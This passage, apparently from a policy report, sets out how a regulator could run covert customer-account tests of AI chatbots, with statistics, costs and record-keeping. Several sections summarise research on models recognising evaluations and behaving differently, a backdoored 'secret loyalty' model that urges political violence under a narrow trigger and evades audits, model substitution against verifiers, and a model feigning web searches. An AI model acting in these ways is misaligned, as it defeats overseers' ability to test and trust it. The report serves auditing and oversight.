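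Each ordinary account sends all 20 requests, one per conversation, and the regulator sends each request through the official interface ten times. Both routes then get the same mix of requests, so a few difficult ones can't create a difference between the routes. The regulator writes several versions of each request that differ in small details, and picks among them at random for both routes.

The regulator also needs control conversations with harmless questions about the same medicines, such as whether to take a tablet with food. Ten of these per account and 100 through the official interface would be enough to spot a large difference. If the two routes also differ on harmless questions, the cause is probably something general about the product. The controls would also reveal whether a chatbot complies with the rule by refusing to discuss medicine at all.

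### Scoring the answers

Before the first test conversation, the regulator has to write down what counts as a violation. "Bad medical advice" is too vague a definition. A better one would cover any answer that recommends stopping a medicine, or gives a timetable for stopping it, without telling the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist first.

Some cases will still be unclear, such as an answer that sets out a complete timetable and then adds that it would be ideal to check with a doctor. The regulator should use practice transcripts to decide how to treat such cases before it sees the real results, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose the reading that gives the more interesting finding.

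Two scorers with pharmacy training then read each transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements. None of them should know which route an answer came from. A scorer who suspects the provider might judge borderline answers from the app more harshly, creating the difference the test is meant to detect.

Removing account names won't always hide a transcript's route. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, answers on paid plans can now combine text with visuals and interactive elements, which a plain interface may not reproduce. The regulator can convert everything to plain text and describe any pictures in words. It can also check whether the scorers were working blind by asking them to guess each transcript's route and seeing whether they do much better than chance.

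Scoring errors matter most when violations are rare. If scorers wrongly mark one safe answer in 100 as a violation, a product that never breaks the rule will appear to break it about four times in 400 conversations. A specialist who doesn't know which route a conversation came through should therefore recheck every apparent violation.

### Innocent reasons for a difference

Official and covert testing can give different answers for reasons unrelated to the auditor, the most obvious being product updates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list changes on 14 days in October 2026. Most concerned features such as slides or payments, but a two-week test is still likely to overlap with some change. If the regulator did all its official testing in the first week and its covert testing in the second, it couldn't separate the effect of the route from the effect of an update.

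The model being tested also depends on the customer's plan. In November 2026, free ChatGPT accounts got GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus subscribers could use the newer GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's pages are sometimes inconsistent about this. The release notes for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna for free users, though the free plan may have changed afterwards. Testers should therefore record what the app displays on the day of the test and not rely on a help page.

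A regulator that wants to protect the general public should start with free accounts. Michigan Public (2026) reported that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February.

| Innocent cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Updates | Test both routes in the same hours and in random order |
| Product experiments and gradual releases | Use many accounts and see whether a few of them produce most of the difference |
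| Routing between models | Record the model shown, and ask the provider for its routing records afterwards |
| Plan and settings | Put every account on the plan that the official interface is supposed to match |
| A switch to another model at a usage limit | Stop before the limit and mark any conversation that crossed it |
| Stored memory | Turn memory off for the main comparison, then test it separately |
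| Region and language | Use one country and one language on both routes |
| Age category | Check it at the start and end of every session |
| Device or app version | Use the same version on every account |

Testers can't control everything in this table. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety", and a question about stopping an antidepressant might well trigger a switch. Switching is part of the product the public gets, so testers shouldn't try to prevent it. If the official interface doesn't switch in the same way, the provider has broken its promise that the interface and the public product behave alike, though perhaps by mistake.

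Turning the chatbot's memory off makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because an official interface usually has no memory of earlier chats, while many customers leave the feature on. With memory off, the regulator learns whether the two routes differ under the same conditions. A smaller set of conversations with memory on would then show whether the answers change when the chatbot can draw on a customer's earlier chats.

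Sometimes the official access is just the standard developer API, which lacks the app's hidden instructions and filters. In that case, the regulator can add a third route by opening an ordinary developer account and asking the same questions through the same API. Any difference between the answers the auditor gets and those an ordinary customer gets can't come from the app. This comparison doesn't show what app users get, but it is a much cleaner test of whether the provider treats the auditor specially.

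If three of the 20 accounts produce nearly all the violations, the provider may be trying out a new version on a few customers. That explanation is less likely if all 20 accounts break the rule at a similar rate and the official interface hardly ever does.

### How many conversations does it take to find one violation?

If the chatbot breaks the rule in a share p of conversations, each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants this to be no more than 5%, so that it has at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation:

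(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The formula gives 59 conversations for a true rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same numbers and is easier to remember.

By the same formula, a regulator that sees no violations in 59 conversations can conclude only that the violation rate is probably below 5%. If the chatbot answers 100,000 such questions a month, thousands of people could still be getting dangerous advice.

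The law determines who has the burden of proof in an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The regulator therefore has to find violations if the law presumes that a chatbot complies. If the law instead presumed that the chatbot gives the forbidden advice at least 1% of the time, the provider would have to show otherwise, and 299 conversations without that advice would be enough at the usual 5% threshold.

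### Comparing the public with the auditor

Comparing two rates takes more conversations than finding one violation. Suppose the chatbot breaks the rule in 2% of conversations with the official auditor and 8% of conversations with the public. The regulator starts from the presumption that the two rates are equal. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance (statisticians call this power) of detecting a gap of that size. The standard approximation for the number of conversations per route is

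n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.08, the regulator needs about 203 conversations per route (7.84 × 0.0932 / 0.0036).

The number of conversations a test needs depends heavily on the size of the gap it is meant to detect. Detecting a difference as large as the one the McGill team found in ChatGPT, 62% against 38%, would take about 65 conversations per route. Telling 2% from 4% would take about 1,140 per route.

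With 80% power, one test in five would miss a real gap of this size, so a negative result doesn't rule one out. A regulator that ran the same comparison for ten kinds of forbidden advice would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the provider treated everyone alike. The regulator should choose its main comparison in advance or set a stricter threshold for each comparison.

### Why 20 accounts are better than one

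The figure of 200 assumes that every conversation is independent. Conversations on the same account aren't quite independent, because they share a history, settings and perhaps a product experiment, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, which is 0 if conversations on one account are no more alike than conversations on different accounts, and 1 if they always give the same result.

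With m conversations per account and a correlation of ρ, the regulator has to multiply its sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05 between conversations on the same account, the covert sample must be 1.95 times as large. It therefore grows from 203 conversations to about 400, or 20 accounts with 20 conversations each. The official interface stores no customer history, so about 200 conversations are enough there.

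The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that the regulator should check with a small pilot. If the true figure were 0.1, the regulator would need about 590 covert conversations, or 30 accounts.

Longer testing can't make up for having too few accounts. If conversations on the same account have a correlation of 0.05, ten accounts can never give more information than 200 independent conversations, slightly fewer than the example needs. Forty accounts with seven conversations each would be enough.

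Suppose the test finds 32 violations in 400 covert conversations and 4 in 200 official ones. The estimated gap is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to ten. The regulator could be fairly confident that the public gets worse advice than the auditor, but could not be confident about how much worse.

A tester should also expect to lose some accounts. If each account has a 5% chance of being lost, a tester who starts with 20 will probably lose at least one. Starting with 23 would give a 97% chance of finishing with at least 20, provided that the discovery of one account doesn't lead to the discovery of others.

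Before testing begins, the regulator should decide what to do with results from accounts it loses. Leaving them out could bias the findings, since accounts that have received several alarming answers may be the most likely to attract the provider's attention.

### Do usage limits leave room?

Each account in the example needs 20 test conversations and ten controls. At three messages per conversation, that makes 90 messages.

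The free version of ChatGPT leaves plenty of room for covert testing. OpenAI introduced unlimited text chats for free users in August, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* adds that safeguards against abuse still apply, so a tester can't count on sending thousands of messages in an afternoon.

Before that change, free users could send ten messages every five hours to the main model at the time, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller one, according to Alphr's *Understanding ChatGPT Generation Limits*. A tester could have fitted three conversations into each five-hour period and, with two periods in a working day, finished her 30 conversations in five days.

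Anthropic and Google no longer publish the message counts needed for an exact calculation. Claude's paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Anthropic says that how quickly a customer uses them up depends on conversation length, model and effort setting. In mid-2025, Anthropic told Pro subscribers to expect at least 45 short messages every five hours. The number on the free plan varied with demand, according to Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*.

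Google moved Gemini to a similar system in May 2026. It now states its limits only as multiples of a standard allowance, which it doesn't give as a number. The $20 AI Pro plan, for example, gets four times that allowance. In April, Google still allowed 30 prompts a day to its Pro model on the AI Plus plan and 100 on AI Pro.

The limits are tightest for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI estimates that Plus customers can send GPT-6 Astra five to 45 messages every five hours in ChatGPT's Work and Codex modes, which carry out longer tasks. For ordinary chats with GPT-6 Pro, which also runs on Astra, Business Standard users get 15 messages a month and Business Premium users get 50 a week.

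The table shows how long one account would need for its 90 messages, assuming two five-hour periods per working day.

| Product and plan | Limit | Shortest time for 30 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | No fixed limit on everyday text | A day or two |
| Claude Pro | At least 45 short messages per five hours (mid-2025 figure) | One day, if the weekly limit allows |
| Gemini Pro model, AI Plus | 30 prompts a day (April 2026 figure) | Three days |
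| GPT-6 Astra in Work or Codex, Plus | About 5 to 45 messages per five hours | One to 15 working days, if the weekly limit allows |
| GPT-6 Pro, Business Premium | 50 messages a week | Two weeks |
| GPT-6 Pro, Business Standard | 15 messages a month | Six months |

The example test therefore fits well within the limits of free ChatGPT, and probably within those of the paid versions of Claude and Gemini. It doesn't fit on Business Standard, because the product would change many times over six months of testing. The regulator could spread the conversations over more accounts, but it would need 80 accounts to hold 400 test conversations within one month, even without the controls.

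Testers can also hold spoken conversations. In September OpenAI limited Plus subscribers to three hours of voice chat a day, enough for 18 ten-minute conversations.

Covert testing is poorly suited to very rare violations, even without a message limit. At three conversations a day each, 20 accounts would need 50 working days to hold the 2,995 conversations required for a violation rate of 0.1%. Each account would hold about 150 of them, and correlation within accounts would make the sample much less informative than the same number of independent conversations. A regulator concerned about such rare violations would do better to demand the provider's records, or to test the kinds of request where violations are more likely.

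### A limit can change the product

When a ChatGPT customer uses up her allowance for the longer thinking settings, OpenAI may continue the chat with another model instead of stopping it. On the $200 Pro plan, ChatGPT automatically switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level once the customer reaches her weekly limit. A tester who missed the switch would attribute the second model's answers to the first.

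Very long conversations can also reach a length limit. When a ChatGPT conversation is full, the app may offer to start a new one with a summary, which can leave out an earlier instruction. Claude can summarise earlier messages automatically while the chat continues. If a summary left out the fact that the tester takes lithium, the later answers would no longer be a fair test. This might happen in a test that imitates months of companionship, but not in one with three short messages.

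Limits can also change at short notice or with demand. When GPT-5 was the main model, Plus subscribers could send it 160 messages every three hours, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* now says only that the plan may include message caps that vary with conditions. The regulator should check the limits in each account's settings before testing and plan to send somewhat fewer messages than they allow.

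### What the example would cost

It would be better to spread the conversations over two working weeks, although the accounts could finish within a few days. At three conversations a day, each account would complete all 30 in ten working days, and this would keep one busy evening or faulty update from dominating the results.

Subscriptions are a small part of the cost, and the free version needs none. ChatGPT Plus and Anthropic's Claude Pro each cost $20 a month in the US, so 23 subscriptions to either would cost $460 a month. An $8 plan such as ChatGPT Go would reduce this to $184. OpenAI and Anthropic bill API use separately, so the regulator may also have to pay for the official route.

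Labour costs much more. If each covert conversation takes ten minutes, including the notes, 23 testers need 115 hours for their 690 conversations. Adding the 300 official conversations makes 990 transcripts. If two scorers each spend three minutes on every transcript, scoring takes another 99 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 214 hours would cost $10,700. Recruitment, legal advice and test design would add to the cost, but a national regulator could afford to repeat the test several times a year.

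### Keeping records that stand up

A provider can easily dispute a single screenshot, so testers should save the full conversation, including the harmless parts and the failed attempts. For each conversation, they should record the exact time and time zone, account, plan, country, settings and the model the app displayed. They should also record any warning or limit message. OpenAI says it notifies users of temporary restrictions for suspected misuse, and a conversation held under such a restriction isn't a fair sample of the ordinary product.

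Screen recordings capture how an answer appeared, which a saved transcript may lose. A filter can cut off an answer halfway, and ChatGPT can start answering while it is still working and add more later. The recording should run until the answer is complete, or the tester may miss a warning at the end.

The regulator can compute a hash of each file on the day of the test to show that nobody edited it later. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. An outside body, such as a court or notary, can keep the list of hashes without seeing the conversations.

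A second tester should then use another account to try to reproduce the worst results. If the chatbot gives the forbidden advice 8% of the time, one attempt will probably produce a safe answer, and the provider may claim that the original result was a fluke. At that rate, she needs 36 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the violation again. She should start soon, before an update changes the product.

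### The provider's right to reply

The provider should see the findings before the regulator publishes them or imposes a penalty, because sometimes only the provider can explain a difference in the results. For example, it may have been testing a new filter on a tenth of its customers that week, or a fault may have sent some questions to the wrong model.

To get a useful reply from the provider, the regulator should send more than a headline figure. It should include the scoring rule, the dates, the results for each route and enough transcripts for the provider to find the conversations in its own records. In return, the regulator should ask which model answered, which filters were active and whether anyone had flagged the accounts. The last answer could reveal special treatment, or show that the provider had mistaken the testers for spammers.

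OpenAI's dispute with Common Sense Media shows why this exchange is worth having before publication. Comparing the testers' timestamps with OpenAI's activation records would have settled whether the parental controls were fully active during the tests.

The regulator should send the provider all this only after finishing the covert work, since the transcripts reveal the test accounts. It should publish the provider's reply next to the results and correct anything the reply shows to be wrong. But the provider shouldn't be able to veto publication or delay it indefinitely by promising more data.

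### Bystanders and emergency alerts

A test conversation shouldn't affect anyone outside the test. Testers should invent patient details and never paste in a real person's medical history. They also shouldn't connect real email accounts or calendars, because ChatGPT can now update calendar events and carry out other tasks through connected apps, and a careless request could cancel a real appointment.

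Questions about stopping an antidepressant can come close to a conversation about suicide. Testers should use scripts that make clear the invented patient feels well, and should end the conversation if the chatbot starts treating it as an emergency. OpenAI's parental alerts involve trained human reviewers, and every false alarm takes up time they may need for a teenager in danger.

If the regulator is testing the alerts themselves, it should run as few conversations as it needs to answer its question. The parent or emergency contact on the account must be a team member who knows about the test. Someone must also be on call with authority to tell the provider or the police that the emergency isn't real. Telling them will expose the account and may end the whole test, but the regulator should accept that rather than let anyone send an ambulance to a fake emergency.

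## What can covert testing not show, and what could fill the gaps?

Even if the provider doesn't know an auditor is testing its product, the model may detect the test from what she types. A product can also have faults that no reasonable list of questions would reveal, and an auditor posing as an ordinary customer can't test systems that customers never see. Other kinds of oversight can cover much of what covert testing misses, but each requires trusting someone.

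### When the model suspects a test

AI models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 conversations, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

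A model can recognise many tests from their wording. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort conversations in the same way. It recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test, and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Its main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The real users it mistook for testers were mostly trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

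Both studies asked the models directly, so they measure how much a model can notice rather than how much it notices unprompted. It is also unclear how often suspicion changes an answer. In one experiment cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, it had at most small effects on answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of being tested "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

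Covert testing is less likely than most methods to make a model suspect a test, because the tester uses the same app as everyone else, with the same hidden instructions. Only her questions can look artificial. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If testers ask what customers ask, the task should make the model about as suspicious of customers as of testers, so the results still describe ordinary use.

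In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a simulated safety test next to a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulation 10% of the time. The figure rose to 26% when the researchers had the model criticise each step of the simulation and then rewrote it. In coding tests, running the model inside a real coding tool raised the figure from 9% to 21%.

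In the original tests, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the simulated user announced something harmful, but in the more realistic tests it more often went along with harm that was hidden in routine work or built up gradually. A covert tester who makes only openly harmful requests could therefore miss the more common kind of failure.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an AI continue each one in the user's style. A judge comparing these continuations with other real sessions preferred the continuation 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for tests invented from scratch. The models' output showed possible suspicion in only five of 900 continuations, though the models could have been suspicious without mentioning it.

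Both teams used AI-simulated users, so the figures may not apply to human testers in a consumer app, but they are another reason to recruit existing customers. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, any violation a tester finds is still real, but a clean result is less reassuring.

### Behaviour with a narrow trigger

A model could also behave well in nearly every conversation and badly in a few that no tester thinks to try. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models by training three sizes of an open model to secretly favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, for instance by committing political violence. They did this in about 70% of such conversations and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

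The researchers then audited the models, varying what the auditor knew across five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, she knew that these can include secret loyalties, and at the third she also knew what triggered the behaviour, but not whom it favoured. At all three levels, five questioning techniques and an automated auditor found nothing in any of the models.

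At the fourth level, the auditor knew the politician but not the trigger. The best technique worked in five of 30 attempts, and several never worked. At the fifth level, she knew both, and the automated auditor brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. Even this result was hard to interpret, because untrained models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers under the same pressure.

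These models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and each technique had only 30 attempts per model. A covert tester would probably do worse, though, because some of the techniques involved writing the start of the model's answer, which a tester can't do in a chat window. Screening the training data did work. An AI monitor picked out the planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although its accuracy fell as the share shrank. An outsider can't do this without the provider's data.

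Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor who sees only the outputs has to guess which inputs matter. Those guesses can also affect the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave an automated auditor extra background material and found that one model's average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. In another pairing, a different kind of material cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

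Covert testing is better at checking a suspected fault than at finding a hidden one. If testers learn the subject and circumstances from a complaint or an insider, they can recreate them using ordinary accounts. Many of the faults that hurt customers are not hidden, as when chatbots claimed to hold medical licences.

### Systems that ordinary customers never see

Some serious risks arise before a product goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model used only inside the company could, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system it runs. No chatbot conversation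 can establish that. (Apollo works as an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.)

Testers with ordinary accounts also can't reach the restricted access levels described earlier, or versions set up for a particular company or government department. A business customer can partly fill this gap by having its own staff ask unannounced test questions. A hospital that buys an assistant for its nurses could do this, although the provider would still know that every question came from that hospital. The government's own inspectors are the natural testers for government systems.

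### Which model answered?

A chatbot's reply doesn't prove what produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a provider could make without a customer noticing, including using a smaller model at busy times, cutting the time allowed for reasoning, and reusing an answer to a similar question. These can be ordinary ways to save money.

Outsiders have the best chance of noticing a substitution when the genuine model is public. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's openly available model, in which the answers from 11 didn't statistically match the original model's. With a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have no original to compare against. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which shows that something has changed but not what.

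Even with a public model, a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own default instructions and randomness settings, usually without documenting them. It also describes why partial substitution is hard to detect. Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests to a weaker model that breaks a rule 20% of the time, while the main model breaks it 2% of the time. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%, and a tester would need about 4,600 conversations by each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

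For a compliance check, it hardly matters which model wrote a dangerous answer, because the customer receives it either way. It matters more when a provider has published safety results for one model and the auditor wants to know whether customers are getting that model. Her transcripts may give her reason to doubt it, but only the provider's records or a technical proof can establish whether they are.

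### Tuning the product to the test

A provider that expects covert tests can prepare for them without identifying the testers. It can improve its answers to the questions they are likely to ask, starting with those in published reports. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change how a model answers them without correcting the underlying flaw.

The test has worked if the provider improves its answers to everyone who asks about stopping a medicine, but not if the fix only works for the published wording and fails a patient who asks in her own words. Testers can look for such a narrow fix by keeping some questions secret. If a chatbot handles the published questions much better than secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably been tuned to the test.

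Public collections of real conversations could supply many new test questions. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real use. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough for choosing subjects to test, but not for measuring how often something happens. Providers can download WildChat too, so testers should rewrite what they take from it.

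### What the alternatives reveal

| Method | What it can reveal | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of usage logs | How often real customers get bad answers, including rare ones | The provider, to supply complete and unaltered logs |
| Evaluators inside the company | Training, internal use and safety procedures | The evaluators to stay independent, and the company to be open with them |
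| Mandatory audits | Whether the company meets its legal duties | The auditor, and the authority that enforces the law |
| Whistleblowers | Intentions and schemes the company hides | The whistleblower, until someone checks the claim |
| Proof of the running model | Which model produced an answer | The designers of the proof, or the maker of a secure chip |

Usage logs are the best source for finding rare problems. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It did this about 35 times in 100,000 conversations, so a covert tester would need roughly 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

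Outsiders could query such logs without reading anyone's conversations. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a system in which the company puts its real logs on a server along with a fake copy. The auditor writes her analysis using the fake copy and submits it to the company. If the company approves, the analysis runs on the real logs and the auditor receives only the answer. However, the company decides which questions to allow and which logs to load.

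Covert tests can help check those logs. In the medicine example, the regulator has her own copies of the 32 covert conversations that contained violations, so all 32 should be in the provider's logs. If the provider had secretly deleted even one in ten bad conversations, without knowing which came from testers, the chance that all 32 had survived would be only about 3%. The regulator should look for them only after the testing is over.

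### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

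OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

These evaluators can examine much that a covert tester never sees, including training, internal use and the company's response to incidents. But the companies offer the access voluntarily and largely set the terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with.

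The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, because keeping up with its internal documents would take most of their time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

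Covert tests could add a check that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. Suppose evaluators read a document that says a filter protects all users under 18. Testers with ordinary accounts can find out whether the filter works for a teenager on the free plan. If it doesn't, the evaluators know to investigate the filter further.

### Required audits and insiders

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. A company can't cancel a required audit if relations deteriorate. But it still chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Medicaid rule avoids. State officials could use covert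 accounts to check whether a published summary matches what customers get.

A whistleblower may be the only source who can prove intent. The tip-offs at San Francisco's airport came to light because a screener wrote a letter. Similarly, an engineer who had seen code for recognising auditors could explain a mismatch that testers had only measured.

Speaking up is risky, however. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Covert testing could take some of the burden off insiders. If an insider reports that free accounts get a weaker filter,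 testers can check the claim without using her documents or her name, though the company might still guess the source from a narrow test.

### Proving which model is running

A technical proof could in principle replace trust in the provider's word. A secure chip can certify what software it is running, or the provider can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that a particular model produced it without revealing the model. Most of these methods are still too slow or too limited for a busy chatbot. *From Models to Services* describes one that works for models with up to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. Lighter methods record a compressed trace of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal a changed model or a changed hidden instruction. All of these methods need the provider's cooperation.

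Proofs of which model a provider ran can also fail if the provider treats verifiers differently from customers. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes this weakness in an earlier scheme, which asked for evidence only after the provider had answered. A provider could serve customers a cheap model and run the advertised one whenever a verifier asked for evidence. Under the paper's scheme, the provider must commit to a record of every answer before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

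Covert accounts are useful here because they can collect proofs from ordinary conversations. If the auditor gets valid proofs only through official access, that is an important finding. But a proof can't show whether an answer was safe, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

### Does covert testing discourage cooperation?

Critics reasonably worry that covert testing could damage trust. Companies are letting evaluators into their offices although few laws require it, and a company that discovers undercover accounts may decide that it gains nothing from being open and withdraw access. The public could then lose more than it gains from the covert tests. Official access lets evaluators find deeper problems, as the secret loyalty experiment shows, and it is the only practical way to investigate something like the Hugging Face break-in. A government that could use only one method and worried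 mainly about catastrophic risks should choose official access.

Evaluators inside the company can find out what it has built, what the model can do and whether the safety procedures are sound, while a covert tester finds out what a customer received on a particular day. Even with full access to the model's inner workings, evaluators would have had to test the ChatGPT app to discover the gap that the McGill team found between it and the API.

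Governments can limit the damage to trust by having different bodies carry out covert testing and evaluations under access agreements. An evaluator who has signed an access agreement shouldn't also run secret accounts, because the company would have good reason to feel deceived. A regulator or consumer body can run them instead and say publicly that it does, without naming the accounts. Banks and tobacconists already face such testing. A company's threat to withdraw access also matters much less once the law requires an audit, as it will in Illinois from 2028.
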